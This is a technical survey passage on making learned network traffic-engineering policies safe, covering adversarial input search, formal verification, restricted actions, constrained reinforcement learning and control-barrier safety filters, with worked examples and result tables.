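Alizadeh and colleagues built LENS, which uses reinforcement learning to find inputs on which a policy performs badly, without needing access to the policy's code or weights. LENS starts from a valid demand matrix, changes several demands, runs both the policy and an exact solver on the new matrix, and uses the gap between their results as its reward. After a first round, it tests each demand by substituting other values. If the gap usually shrinks, LENS fixes that demand at its current value and continues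 with the others. Searching in stages produced gaps at least 50% larger than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

The tests covered LMTE and Teal on the B4 network. Both had been trained on 20,000 synthetic traffic matrices until they scored above 99.5% on test traffic. Each search ran with a wide range of traffic and again with two limits: no single demand could exceed the largest one in the training data, and total demand could not exceed the largest total in that data. After each change to a matrix, LENS replaced it with the nearest matrix within the limits.

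The table puts the results beside those for the other methods. All gaps are percentages of total link capacity.

| Method | Network | Largest gap found, wide range of traffic | Largest gap found, restricted traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand pinning (conventional) | Cogentco | 33.9% | almost the same |
| POP (conventional) | Cogentco | 20% | almost the same |
| Demand pinning (conventional) | Abilene | 21.9% | – |
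| DOTE (learned) | Abilene | 73.1% | – |
| LMTE (learned) | B4 | 57.5% | 15.4% |
| Teal (learned) | B4 | 64.7% | 9.4% |

The networks and the restrictions differ, so the table should not be read as a ranking. It suggests that the most extreme failures of LMTE and Teal require traffic well outside the range of their training data. The remaining gaps still matter to an operator. On a network with 10 Tb/s of total link capacity, a gap of 9.4% means that the policy fails to deliver 940 Gb/s of traffic that a better routing would carry.

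These results are also limited evidence about the published systems, because Alizadeh and colleagues trained their own copies, and their LMTE used a different language model from the one Yuan and colleagues used. The training traffic came from a gravity model, so a policy trained on records of real traffic might have fewer weaknesses.

Limits based on past traffic can also exclude real dangers. If total demand in the two-path example was 12 Gb/s in every training matrix, the limit on the total would rule out the case where 6 Gb/s of new traffic joins the long path. An operator could add specific events to the permitted set, such as the loss of a data centre or a planned backup, even if they are not in the records.

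### From single inputs to regions

A single bad traffic matrix has hundreds of exact values and will almost certainly never occur, so an operator needs to know how far the traffic can differ from it and still cause trouble. In the two-path example with x fixed at 0.5, b = 6 is a single bad input, but every b above 4 overloads the long path, and up to b = 8 a better split would have avoided any overload. The operator can check past records for how often b was between 4 and 8.

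*Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a tool that finds such regions automatically. XPlain extends a bad input from MetaOpt into a range of similar inputs. It then tests statistically whether gaps are larger inside the range than outside it, and discards ranges that fail the test.

To explain a region, XPlain draws many inputs from it and records which paths only the heuristic uses and which only the best routing uses. For demand pinning, XPlain used 3,000 inputs and 20 minutes of computing to find that the heuristic kept a small demand on its shortest path while the best routing moved it elsewhere. An engineer could then change the rule or use another method whenever traffic enters the region.

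Karimi and colleagues present XPlain as a proof of concept, and their examples have only a few demands. XPlain also relies on MetaOpt, so a user must first describe the method being tested in a form that MetaOpt can solve, which is difficult for a large neural network. A region in hundreds of dimensions would also be much harder to describe than a range of b.

### What formal verification can prove

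A search can miss bad inputs. Formal verification tries to rule them out by proving that a policy meets a stated condition for every input in a given range.

A common method calculates upper and lower limits on a policy's output over a range of inputs. We can use it to try to prove that the two-path policy, now with w = 0.18, overloads neither path for any b from 0 to 6. Over this range x lies between 0.5 and 0.75, so the short path never receives more than 9 Gb/s. For the long path, the simplest calculation combines the lowest x with the highest b and gives 6 + 6 = 12 Gb/s, which is above capacity. But that combination never occurs, because x is low only when b is low.

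Splitting the range gives tighter limits. For b from 0 to 3, the long path receives at most 9 Gb/s. From 3 to 4.5 the limit is 8.9 Gb/s, and from 4.5 to 6 it is 9.7 Gb/s. All three limits are below 10 Gb/s, which completes the proof for every value of b in the range, including untested ones.

The work of verifying a policy grows quickly with the number of inputs. Splitting the range of each of GEANT's 506 demands in half would create 2^506 cases, a number with 153 digits. Practical verifiers use tighter bounds and need far fewer cases, but they can still fail on large networks. Alizadeh and colleagues consider it intractable to turn a model with billions of parameters into a faithful formal description. Teal is difficult for another reason. It runs an iterative procedure after its neural network to repair infeasible outputs, and MetaOpt cannot express the combination.

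A proof about one decision also guarantees little about a sequence of decisions. A controller that corrects the whole measured imbalance at every step (k = 1) passes a check of any single step with current measurements, but it swings traffic between the paths forever when the measurements are one interval old. To rule out such swings, a proof must follow the network through many steps, including delays, queues and senders that slow down after losses. Small uncertainties in the limits can grow at each step until the limits are too wide to prove anything. The proof also applies only to the network model it uses.

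Verification has made more progress with congestion controllers, the programs that decide how fast a sender transmits. They use a few measurements from one connection, such as delay and packet loss, so verification has far fewer inputs to cover. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe a controller called Canopy, whose designers built formal verification into its training to reduce unstable reactions to unfamiliar inputs.

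### Learned controllers that held up better

Chen and colleagues also provide evidence that learned methods are not always more fragile than conventional ones. They compared two learned congestion controllers, Canopy and Orca, with four conventional controllers. A program trained by reinforcement learning varied the available bandwidth to make each controller perform as badly as possible, within limits on how abruptly the bandwidth could change. The tests sent real packets over emulated links.

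Performance fell by 12% for Orca and 7% for Canopy. It fell further for the conventional controllers, by 17% for TCP Vegas, 18% for TCP Illinois, 19% for Cubic and 30% for TCP LP. Chen and colleagues found that the learned controllers adjusted more precisely to changes in bandwidth, while the conventional ones followed rigid rules. Part of TCP LP's fall is due to its being designed to give way to other traffic at the first sign of congestion.

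This experiment concerns sending rates, not routing. It shows that a learned method can have milder bad cases than conventional methods for the same task, but it doesn't show that learned routing is robust. A congestion controller receives new measurements many times a second and can quickly correct a mistake on its one connection, whereas a TE policy may set traffic shares for hundreds of pairs of sites and leave them in place for five minutes.

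Chen and colleagues then retrained Orca on the difficult bandwidth patterns. Its use of available bandwidth under hostile conditions rose from 85.5% to 91.7%, and its performance under ordinary conditions changed by less than 1%. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest retraining learned traffic engineering systems on bad traffic matrices in the same way, but have not yet tested whether this would reduce the gaps they found or worsen average performance.

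## Restricting what a policy can change

Operators use testing and verification to look for a policy's worst outputs. They can also limit which outputs the controller accepts, so that even the worst accepted output does little harm. This requires no knowledge of the neural network. If the controller in the two-path example accepts only values of x from 0.2 to 0.8, neither path can receive more than 9.6 Gb/s when demand is 12 Gb/s, even if the policy's weights are random.

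The limits on x depend on assumptions about traffic. When demand is 16 Gb/s, x = 0.8 would put 12.8 Gb/s on the short path. Limiting x to between 0.4 and 0.6 would be safe at that demand, but it would exclude x = 0.75, the best split when demand is 12 Gb/s and the long path also carries 6 Gb/s of other traffic.

### The worst outcome of each kind of output

A policy that chooses the next hop separately for every router and destination can create routing loops. For example, two routers might each send packets for a third site to the other. With a typical hop limit of 64, each packet would cross the link between them about 32 times in each direction before a router drops it, so 0.5 Gb/s of this traffic would need 16 Gb/s of capacity each way.

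Link weights, which LOGGIA uses, prevent routing loops if they are positive and all routers use the same ones. Each router then passes a packet to a neighbour that is closer to the destination, so the packet can never return to a router it has left. Brief loops can still form while new weights spread through the network, because some routers are using the old ones. Even with consistent weights, a very low weight on one link can attract traffic from all over the network.

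A policy that only splits traffic among precomputed paths cannot create loops, because the operator can check every path in advance, but traffic between many pairs of sites can still overload a link that their paths share. If the policy can reroute only a few flows, most traffic stays where the conventional protocol put it, which limits how much traffic the policy can add to any link.

| Policy's output | Loops or unreachable destinations | Highest possible load on a link |
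|---|---|---|
| Next hops | Both possible | Many times the traffic sent, because packets circulate |
| Link weights | Loops only while routers use different weights | The full demand of every pair that the weights can steer over the link |
| Shares over precomputed paths | None while the paths are intact | The full demand of every pair with a path over the link |
| New paths for a few flows | None while the paths are intact | The default load plus all the rerouted flows |

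Any of these outputs can still overload a link. Several designs therefore leave part of the decision to a conventional optimiser.

### CFR-RL: moving a tenth of the flows

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *CFR-RL*, used a learned policy to choose which flows to move and a linear program to decide where they go. A flow here means all the traffic from one site to another. In each interval, the system works as follows:

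1. The controller measures the traffic matrix and passes it to the neural network.
2. The network gives every flow a probability, and the policy uses these to select a tenth of the flows, called critical flows.
3. The linear program calculates the load that all the other flows place on each link under equal-cost multipath. It treats this load as fixed and divides the critical flows among the links so that the MLU is as low as possible.
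4. The controller installs rules for the critical flows. Rules from the previous interval expire, and flows that are no longer critical return to equal-cost multipath.

Training happens offline on past traffic matrices. For each selection, the training program solves the linear program and gives the policy a reward of 1/MLU.

Having the policy choose the critical flows and a linear program place them suits both methods. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 flows out of 100, too many to try, but placing 10 known flows is an easy linear program. If the policy also placed the flows, it would have to output the share of each critical flow to send over each link, and reinforcement learning is slow and unreliable with so many continuous outputs.

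The design also limits the harm from a bad selection. Whichever flows the policy picks, the linear program can leave them on their equal-cost paths, so the MLU it calculates can't be meaningfully higher than under equal-cost multipath for the same traffic matrix. If the matrix is accurate, a policy that picks useless flows misses a chance to relieve a busy link but doesn't create a new overload.

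Zhang and colleagues tested CFR-RL in simulation on four networks of 12 to 49 nodes. The smallest, Abilene, had recorded traffic, and the others had synthetic traffic. The selected flows carried 21.3% of all traffic on Abilene and 10.0% to 11.3% on the others. On Abilene, CFR-RL's MLU was on average about 3% above the lowest possible. It balanced load about 33% better there than equal-cost multipath and 7% better than a simple rule that moved the largest flows from the most congested links. On two of the other networks, its advantage over that rule was only 1.3% and 3.5%.

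These tests used a random 70% of the matrices for training and the rest for testing. On Abilene, many test matrices therefore came only five minutes before or after a training matrix. In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on one week and tested it on the next. They report results above 95% of the optimum, except for several matrices on the second day. They suggest that this traffic may have differed from the training data, or that rerouting a tenth of the flows may not have been enough to relieve the busiest links.

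### DATE: limiting how much traffic moves

Moving traffic can also make packets arrive out of order, as in the LOGGIA tests, and this can cause senders to slow down. A single flow between two sites may contain a huge number of connections. *DATE*, by Ye, Zhang and colleagues, cites Sprint backbone measurements of more than 250,000 active connections a minute on one 2.5 Gb/s link.

DATE followed CFR-RL in 2021 and came from most of the same researchers. It measures disturbance, the percentage of all traffic that changes path from one interval to the next. This includes flows that return to equal-cost multipath, which CFR-RL's figures leave out. DATE selects 20% of the flows and places them with the same kind of linear program, but its policy receives a lower reward if disturbance exceeds a target:

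reward = 1 / (MLU × (1 + (excess disturbance in percentage points)²))

With a target of 5%, a disturbance of 6% halves the reward, and one of 8% reduces it to a tenth. There is no penalty below the target.

On Abilene, with this target, disturbance was at most 4.7% in 99% of the test intervals but reached 9% in the worst ones. The target is therefore a preference the policy learns in training, and the controller doesn't enforce it. With a target of 15%, disturbance stayed below 11.3% in 99% of intervals, and load balancing was 26.9% better than with equal-cost multipath. SMORE, a conventional method that adjusts the shares of all flows, moved 16.6% of the traffic on average on the same network.

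A few linear constraints can express disturbance exactly when traffic is split over fixed paths, although Ye and colleagues consider this too difficult in a conventional optimisation. The amount of traffic that moves is the sum of all the reductions in path shares, each multiplied by the demand of its source-destination pair, and a linear program can keep this sum below a fixed limit.

A strict limit can also prolong an overload. In the earlier case, 6 Gb/s of other traffic joins the long path while x is 0.5. If the controller updates every five minutes and may move only 0.6 Gb/s each time, the overload would not end until the fourth update, 15 minutes after the first. Ye and colleagues suggest training several policies with different targets and switching to one with a higher target when traffic surges. The operator then needs a reliable way to tell when to switch.

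### Teal: correcting a learned proposal

CFR-RL's linear program becomes slower as the network grows. *Teal* runs a neural network first, then a fast approximate optimiser. A graph neural network computes features of the topology and traffic, and a small policy network uses them to divide each demand among four precomputed paths. The policy handles each demand separately, so a graphics processor (GPU) can process thousands at once. During training, *Teal* changes one demand's shares while holding the others fixed, to measure how much that demand contributed to the total traffic delivered.

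To reduce overloads, Teal then adjusts the neural network's proposal with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a large optimisation into many small ones and repeats three steps. First, it adjusts each path's traffic towards the amounts its links can accept. Then it recalculates what each link can accept. Finally, wherever the two amounts differ, it records the difference as a penalty that shifts traffic away in the next round.

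A simplified version for the two-path example shows the effect. Suppose the policy proposes x = 0.9, which puts 10.8 Gb/s on the short path and 1.2 Gb/s on the long one:

1. The short path can accept only 10 Gb/s and the long path accepts its 1.2 Gb/s, which leaves 0.8 Gb/s unplaced. The program divides this equally, giving 10.4 and 1.6 Gb/s.
2. The short path is still 0.4 Gb/s over its limit, so the program subtracts 0.4 from its accepted amount. The targets are now 9.6 and 1.6 Gb/s. Dividing the missing 0.8 Gb/s equally gives 10 and 2 Gb/s, and the overload is gone.

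After one round, the short path would still be 4% over capacity. In a real network, many paths share each link, so correcting one link can overload another. Removing every overload may therefore take many rounds. Teal performs two rounds on networks with fewer than 100 nodes and five on larger ones. This reduces overloads but isn't guaranteed to remove them all.

Bothra and colleagues also point out that Teal's version of ADMM ignores the rule that shares cannot be negative, then moves any negative result back into the permitted range. The resulting errors can build up from round to round, and there is no bound on how far the final routing may be from the optimum.

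The researchers tested Teal on 20 days of traffic recorded on Microsoft's WAN in 2022. For the larger networks, they assigned the recorded demands to random pairs of nodes. On a network of 1,739 nodes, Teal took about a second and delivered 89.4% of demand. The best conventional method that could run on this network took about 190 seconds and delivered roughly 6% less, partly because old routes stayed in place while it was computing.

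When computing time is ignored, Teal delivered 4.8% less traffic than the optimum on a 754-node network. On Microsoft's own topology, an exact solver took less than a second, so a learned method wasn't needed for this objective.

Without ADMM, Teal delivered 2% to 2.5% less demand, so most of its performance came from the neural network. When the goal was a low MLU, the researchers left ADMM out because the neural network already did well enough. That version of Teal has no step that corrects an overload.

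### Enero: improving a routing one change at a time

Enero (Almasan, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler optimiser. Like the earlier policy from some of the same researchers, it sends selected demands through an intermediate node and leaves the rest of the route to OSPF. Packets may pass the same router twice on a detour, but they do not loop endlessly, because OSPF carries them first to the intermediate node and then to the destination.

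Enero starts from the OSPF routing and considers only some of the demands that cross the five busiest links. The policy chooses an intermediate node for each of these demands. If the result doesn't have a lower MLU than OSPF, Enero returns to the OSPF routing. A local search then reroutes one demand at a time to lower the MLU further, and stops when no single change would lower it or time runs out.

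For the measured traffic matrix, the final MLU is therefore never higher than under OSPF. Almasan and colleagues present this as a way to give operators a minimum level of performance. Because the comparison is with OSPF, a new result could still be worse than the routing already in use, unless the controller also compares those two before making a change.

Almasan and colleagues trained Enero's policy on three networks and tested it on 74, including those three, all with synthetic traffic. In a closer study of three networks not used in training, OSPF produced an MLU of about 1.1. The policy alone reduced it below 1 on two and to about 1 on the third, and the local search lowered it further on all three. Enero took 4.5 seconds on average.

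On most of the 74 networks, the learned policy performed about as well as DEFO, a conventional optimiser that ran for 180 seconds. It did poorly on a few networks where, unlike in the training networks, many shortest paths shared the same links. The comparison with OSPF limits the harm in such cases, but it cannot remove an overload that OSPF already causes.

### Newer solvers without the neural network

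Teal uses a neural network partly because ADMM takes too many rounds from a random starting point. Recent conventional solvers start from the previous routing instead, which is usually close to the new optimum. Ghavidel and colleagues illustrate this with two demands on a four-node network, using a simpler method based on prices. When the demands change, the old routing gives an MLU of 1. The MLU falls to 0.875 after one round and 0.8 after two, and eventually returns to the optimum of 0.75.

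GATE, the solver of Bothra and colleagues, runs ADMM on a GPU. The GPU made it 15 to 20 times faster, and starting from the previous solution made it a further 4 to 6 times faster. On recorded traffic from two large cloud WANs, GATE reached near-optimal solutions 4 to 10 times faster than the best existing methods. Unlike Teal's version of ADMM, GATE's is guaranteed to reach the optimum if it runs long enough. If it stops early, a final step corrects any allocation that still breaks a limit.

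These results weaken the case for a learned starting point, at least while traffic changes gradually. After a major link failure, the previous routing may be a poor place to start, and a trained model might save more time. A direct comparison would have to include such failures and measure the remaining overloads as well as the speed.

The final correction in GATE also depends on whether the operator can hold traffic back. A cloud company that controls its own senders can reduce an allocation until it fits the available capacity. An internet provider that has to accept whatever its customers send can only move traffic to other paths, and sometimes no path has enough capacity.

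### The price of restriction

A policy with fewer permitted actions has fewer ways to improve the network. In DATE's tests with a disturbance target of 10%, selecting 20% of flows instead of 10% improved load balancing by 6.7%. Enero sends each demand along a single route, so it cannot split the 12 Gb/s in the two-path example and would always overload one path.

Restricting a policy also does not protect against congestion caused by the traffic it leaves in place. If 100 equal flows load a link to 120% of its capacity and the policy may move only ten of them, moving all ten to other links still leaves the load at 108%. A surge spread over many small flows is therefore harder for CFR-RL or DATE to relieve than one caused by a few large ones.

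The guarantee that a routing is no worse than the default also applies only to the traffic matrix that the optimiser received. Suppose the demand from A to B is 9 Gb/s, all on the short path by default. To minimise the MLU, the optimiser moves half of it to the long path. If 6 Gb/s of other traffic then appears on the long path, that path receives 10.5 Gb/s and overloads. Under the default routing, the long path would have carried 6 Gb/s and the short path 9 Gb/s. If the controller could have moved at most 3 Gb/s, the long path would have carried 9 Gb/s and neither path would have overloaded.

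## Correcting unsafe actions before they reach the routers

A fixed limit on a policy's output is either too loose when the network is busy or too strict when it is quiet. Designers can adapt the limit to network conditions by penalizing the policy for violations during training, so that it learns to avoid them, or by adding a safety filter that checks each proposed action and replaces any predicted to break a limit.

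### Penalties and limits on the average

The simplest way to discourage unsafe actions is to subtract a penalty from the policy's reward, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. It has to exceed what the policy gains from the unsafe action, so the designer has to know that gain in advance. For example, if overloading the short path adds 2 points to the reward per interval, a penalty of 1 point is too small and one of 3 points is enough.

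Constrained reinforcement learning replaces this guess with an explicit budget. The training program looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γ^t · r_t], subject to E[Σ γ^t · c_t] ≤ d

where r_t is the reward at step t, c_t is a cost and d is the budget. The cost might be 1 when a link is above its limit and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99 the weights γ^t add up to 100, so d = 1 allows violations in about 1% of steps.

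*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) defines a policy as safe if its expected cost is below a threshold. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the standard constraint as a limit on the mean. But the cost at any particular moment can be far from the mean. Violations in 1% of five-minute intervals could amount to about 14 minutes a day, or to one overload a year lasting more than three and a half days. If the cost is the MLU and its average must stay below 0.91, a policy that spends equal time at 0.6 and 1.2 meets the limit while overloading a link half the time.

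Limits also break during training, because the program has to find the right price for a violation by trial and error. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives the usual rule. The program subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, measures the average cost J, and then adjusts λ:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η · (J − d)

Suppose the budget allows overloads in 1% of intervals, and the policy overloads a link in 11% of intervals whenever the reward for an overload exceeds the penalty λ. Each overload again earns 2 points, η is 1 and λ starts at 0. While the overloads continue, each update raises λ by 0.1, so they stop after 20 updates, when λ reaches 2. After that, λ falls by 0.01 per update, and the overloads return as soon as it drops below 2. From then on, one update period in eleven has overloads in 11% of its intervals and the other ten have none, so the long-run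 average is exactly 1%.

Real policies change more gradually than this, but *CSPO* (2026) also warns that standard updates of this kind may overshoot and oscillate where the cost is very sensitive to the policy. Some theoretical work accepts violations during learning and bounds only their total. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) requires the total to grow more slowly than the number of training episodes. For example, if the total grew as the square root of the number of episodes, there would be 100 violations after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the rate would fall towards zero but violations would continue.

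*Towards Safe Load Balancing based on Control Barrier Functions* (Dinh, Quang and Leguay, 2024) credits a 2021 design by Kamri and others as the first to apply constrained learning to load balancing, with a constraint on rejected traffic. The paper calls the guarantees of such methods "soft" and proposes checking every action instead.

### Control barrier functions

Their check comes from control engineering, where researchers developed it for machines such as robots. A control barrier function h gives every state a number, which is at least 0 if the state is safe and negative if it is not. If each link in the two-path example must stay at or below 90% of its capacity, a suitable function is h = 0.9 − MLU. The controller may take an action only if

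h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(state)

where α is greater than 0 and at most 1.

If the network starts in a safe state, h is at least 0, so the right-hand side is at least 0 and the next state is also safe. The same argument applies to every later step, so a network that starts in the safe set never leaves it. Engineers call this property forward invariance.

α sets how quickly the network may approach the limit. At 12 Gb/s and x = 0.5, the MLU is 0.6 and h is 0.3. With α = 1, the next h must be at least 0, which allows any x up to 0.75. With α = 0.5, the next h must be at least 0.15, so x can rise only to 0.625. If the policy keeps proposing x = 0.9, the filter allows 0.625, then 0.688, then 0.719, and the split approaches 0.75 without reaching it.

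A filter normally outputs the permitted action closest to the proposal, to interfere as little as possible. The table shows what happens to a proposal of x = 0.9 when α = 1.

| Demand | Safe range of x | x after the filter | MLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gb/s | 0 to 1 | 0.9 (unchanged) | 0.72 |
| 12 Gb/s | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 16 Gb/s | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 19 Gb/s | none | 0.5 | 0.95 |

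At 19 Gb/s, no split is safe, because the two paths together may carry only 18 Gb/s under the 90% limit. The proof of invariance does not apply here, since it requires that the controller can always find a permitted action. The filter can only choose the least bad split, x = 0.5, which breaks the limit but avoids an overload. Above 20 Gb/s, an overload is unavoidable unless the operator can hold traffic back.

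A conservative α can cause the same deadlock earlier. If demand rises from 12 to 16 Gb/s while x = 0.5, the rule with α = 0.5 requires h to be at least 0.15, but the best split gives only 0.1. No action satisfies the rule, even though x = 0.5 keeps both links below 90%.

The least bad action also depends on which traffic matters most. At 21 Gb/s, an even split drops 1 Gb/s in total but causes losses on both paths. Sending 9 Gb/s over the short path and 12 Gb/s over the long one drops 2 Gb/s, but keeps the short path free of losses for phone calls.

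### What the proof needs from the model

To apply the rule, the filter has to predict the next state. For link loads, this is simple arithmetic if the filter has the correct demand. If it chooses x = 0.75 for a demand of 12 Gb/s and demand then rises to 14 Gb/s, the short path receives 10.5 Gb/s and overloads. The 90% limit leaves room for demand to grow by only a ninth, to 13.3 Gb/s.

Delay and packet loss have no such formula, so a filter that limits them needs a model learned from measurements. If the designer knew that the model's error in MLU never exceeded 0.05, the filter could cap the predicted MLU at 0.85 instead of 0.9, and the proof would hold again. For a neural network, designers usually know only the average error on test data, which does not limit the error on unfamiliar traffic. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) point out in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier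 Certificates* that existing methods for certifying learned controllers with neural barrier functions give guarantees only under fixed, ideal dynamics.

Searching for a correction can amplify the effect of model errors. A filter that compares many candidates and keeps the one with the lowest predicted delay tends to select candidates whose delay the model has underestimated. This becomes more likely as the filter compares more candidates.

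Checking only one step ahead is another weakness. If the operator limits how much traffic may move per update, a split that passes the check now can take several updates to correct once demand rises. Predictive safety filters address this by planning several steps ahead. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026), these filters have so far relied on physical equations or on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that becomes slow with large amounts of data. The paper uses groups of neural networks instead, but it is not about communication networks. Planning further ahead would also still require forecasting the rise in demand.

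### Huawei's filter for link capacity

Dinh, Quang and Leguay work at Huawei's research centre in Paris. Their filter limits only link load, so it needs no learned model. It protects a policy that divides traffic between pairs of sites over two paths each. The policy receives the current demands and proposes the splits. Its reward is the negative of a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.8 on average delay and 0.2 on MLU. The filter then works as follows:

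1. It calculates the MLU that the proposed splits would cause. If this is at most 100%, the proposal goes to the routers unchanged.
2. Otherwise, it finds the pairs of sites whose traffic crosses an overloaded path. For each of them it moves a random share of the traffic, up to 0.3, from the busier path to the other one.
3. It generates hundreds of such candidates and keeps those with an MLU of at most 100%. Of these, it chooses the one closest to the original proposal.
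4. If it finds no safe candidate, it uses the one with the lowest MLU.

In effect, this is the barrier rule with h = 1 − MLU and α = 1. Dinh and colleagues describe the corrected action as "quasi-guaranteed to be safe", because a random search can miss a safe split that exists. This may be rare with six pairs of sites, but a large network has thousands of pairs. Finding the nearest split that keeps every link within capacity is a linear program, so an exact solver would either find that split or prove that none exists.

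The first version of the study simulated a company with a headquarters and three branches. It compared three ways of choosing which traffic to move: at random, from pairs with very unequal paths, or from pairs with an overloaded path. Only the last resulted in no rejected traffic during training.

### Two simulators, two levels of safety

In an extended version, Dinh and colleagues moved to the Abilene network, with traffic in both directions between three pairs of nodes. Each pair had a fast path with little capacity and a slower path with more. They used two learning algorithms: DDPG, which reuses old records, and PPO, which learns only from its recent actions.

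The first simulator calculates flows and delays from formulas. Without the filter, both algorithms overloaded links early in training, and the network rejected traffic. DDPG overloaded links again around step 200,000, long after it had appeared to settle. With the filter, the network accepted all traffic throughout training.

The filter was less necessary in testing. On 100 samples of similar traffic, the trained policies kept the MLU below 100% even without it. With the filter, PPO's delay stayed close to the optimum, which a conventional solver had computed from the same delay formula. The researchers call this near-optimal but show the gap only in graphs. DDPG, also with the filter, had many delay peaks when demand was high, although no link exceeded its capacity.

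Such peaks are possible because a limit of 100% does little to keep delay low. At 12 Gb/s the filter would move a proposal of x = 0.9 to just under 0.833, which leaves the short path almost full. In this simulator, queueing delay is ten times as long on a link that is 90% full as on an empty one, and a hundred times as long at 99%.

The filter also slows both decisions and training. PPO needed 0.39 seconds for the 100 samples without the filter and about 8 seconds with it, while the solver needed 81 seconds. At 0.08 seconds per decision, PPO with the filter is fast enough for a controller that acts every few minutes. Training took about 13 hours on a graphics processor with the filter and under an hour without it.

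The second simulator, like LOGGIA's, is based on NS-3 and includes TCP, so the splits no longer exactly determine link loads. The researchers report that congestion was "hardly seen" during training with the filter, which is a weaker result than no rejected traffic. In an 800-second test, the average delay with the filter was 6.73 milliseconds for PPO and 6.97 for DDPG. Delays were slightly higher without the filter because the policies sometimes put too much traffic on some links. Both filtered policies also had lower delays than the conventional solver, whose delay formula did not match the packet simulator. The solver's result is therefore no longer the optimum, and it is unknown how far the policies are from the true optimum in this simulator.

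The researchers also tested policies trained in the first simulator on the second without further training, which resembles moving from a simulator to a real network. The unfiltered policies had higher MLUs and longer delays, and the filter reduced both. This is better evidence for the filter than the ordinary tests because the policies were working in unfamiliar conditions, but it still covers only one small network with six traffic demands.

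### Filtering for delay and loss

*Safety-Aware Multi-Class QoS Control in SD-WAN via Ensemble-Based Neural CBFs* (Bista, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that limits delay and packet loss directly, because customers notice these more than link loads. The network, simulated in NS-3, joins two company sites by an internet connection and a private line. Voice traffic may have at most 40 milliseconds of delay and 1% loss, and video at most 60 milliseconds and 3%. Best-effort traffic, such as file downloads, has no limit. Once a second, the policy chooses how much of each class to send over the private line.

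The filter has four barrier functions, one for each limit. The one for voice delay, h, is 40 milliseconds minus the delay. The filter predicts the next state with an ensemble of five neural networks trained on the results of earlier routing decisions. It averages their predictions and adds a margin that grows with their disagreement: 0.15 times the standard deviation of the predictions at medium load and 0.3 times at high load.

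These margins are small. If the five networks predict voice delays of 37, 38, 39, 40 and 41 milliseconds, the average is 39 and the standard deviation is 1.4, so at high load the filter uses an estimate of 39.4 milliseconds and accepts the action. If true delays were normally distributed with the same average and spread, about a quarter of them would exceed the 40-millisecond limit. To save computing time, the filter also accepts actions whose predicted violations total less than 3.2 milliseconds, so a predicted voice delay of 43 milliseconds can pass.

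When the filter rejects a proposal, it adjusts one class's share at a time, trying 11 values around the current one, and goes through the three classes up to twice. It chooses the candidate with the smallest voice violation and uses video only to break ties. Best-effort traffic does not affect the choice. If no candidate meets all the limits, the filter uses the least bad one. The correction takes less than 5 milliseconds.

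Like Dinh and colleagues' program, the training program records the corrected action instead of the proposal, because the outcome results from the action the routers carried out. If the filter changed a proposed x = 0.9 to 0.75 and the program recorded 0.9 with the good result, the policy would learn that 0.9 is a good choice. When the program records 0.75, the policy can learn to propose safe splits itself. The filter corrected about 35% of actions early in training and about 15% at the end, so even the trained policy regularly needed correction.

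The ensemble also needs decisions to train on, which Bista and colleagues collected in a separate exploration phase before the filter existed. They give the number of decisions as both 20,000 and 80,000, which would take about 5.6 or 22 hours at one per second. Exploring without the filter is harmless in a simulator, but on a live network it would create the risk the filter is meant to prevent, unless the operator could train on existing logs that covered enough different splits.

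### Gains for voice and video, losses for downloads

Bista and colleagues trained each policy for 800 episodes of 100 seconds and tested it on 20 new episodes of 50 seconds. They report compliance, the percentage of time that traffic met its limits. Joint compliance is the percentage of time that voice and video both met their limits simultaneously. Medium load was 45% to 60% of the two paths' combined capacity, and high load was 70% to 85%, with periodic congestion. They built their own version of Dinh and colleagues' method for comparison.

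| Load | Method | Joint compliance in training | Joint compliance in use | Best-effort compliance in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | With the filter | 82.1% | 95.3% | 41.5% |
| Medium | Without the filter | 71.4% | 88.3% | 96.5% |
| Medium | Dinh and colleagues' method | 72.7% | 92.7% | 75.5% |
| High | With the filter | 57.1% | 73.5% | 54.9% |
| High | Without the filter | 26.4% | 63.2% | 52.2% |
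| High | Dinh and colleagues' method | 34.9% | 40.6% | 83.9% |

The filter helped most during training at high load, which is also when an untrained policy is most dangerous. It more than doubled joint compliance there. In use at high load, it raised joint compliance by about ten percentage points. Voice met its limits 90.2% of the time with the filter and 85.1% without it, while video met its limits 79.0% of the time with the filter and 73.6% without it.

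This harmed best-effort traffic mainly at medium load, where its compliance fell from 96.5% to 41.5% while joint compliance rose by only seven percentage points. Bista and colleagues attribute the loss to the order of priorities, which leaves best-effort traffic with whatever congestion remains. But the network had spare capacity at medium load, and the unfiltered policy served all three classes fairly well. Adding best-effort traffic as a third priority, to choose between candidates that are equally good for voice and video, might recover some of the loss without harming either.

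At high load, Dinh and colleagues' filter did worse than no filter. This is consistent with their own results, because the filter protects link capacity, and a link within capacity can still delay video by more than 60 milliseconds. The comparison also relies on a version of their filter built by the designers of a competing method. At medium load, Dinh and colleagues' filter came within three points of the new filter on joint compliance and did far less harm to best-effort traffic.

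### How much depends on the design

Bista and colleagues varied parts of the design at high load. The table gives compliance in use; the third row is the standard design.

| Design | Voice | Video | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 85.1% | 73.6% | 63.2% |
| 1 model, 11 values per share | 89.9% | 65.7% | 60.6% |
| 5 models, 11 values per share | 90.2% | 79.0% | 73.5% |
| 10 models, 11 values per share | 72.9% | 98.6% | 72.9% |
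| 5 models, 7 values per share | 98.4% | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| 5 models, 15 values per share | 98.6% | 82.2% | 81.6% |

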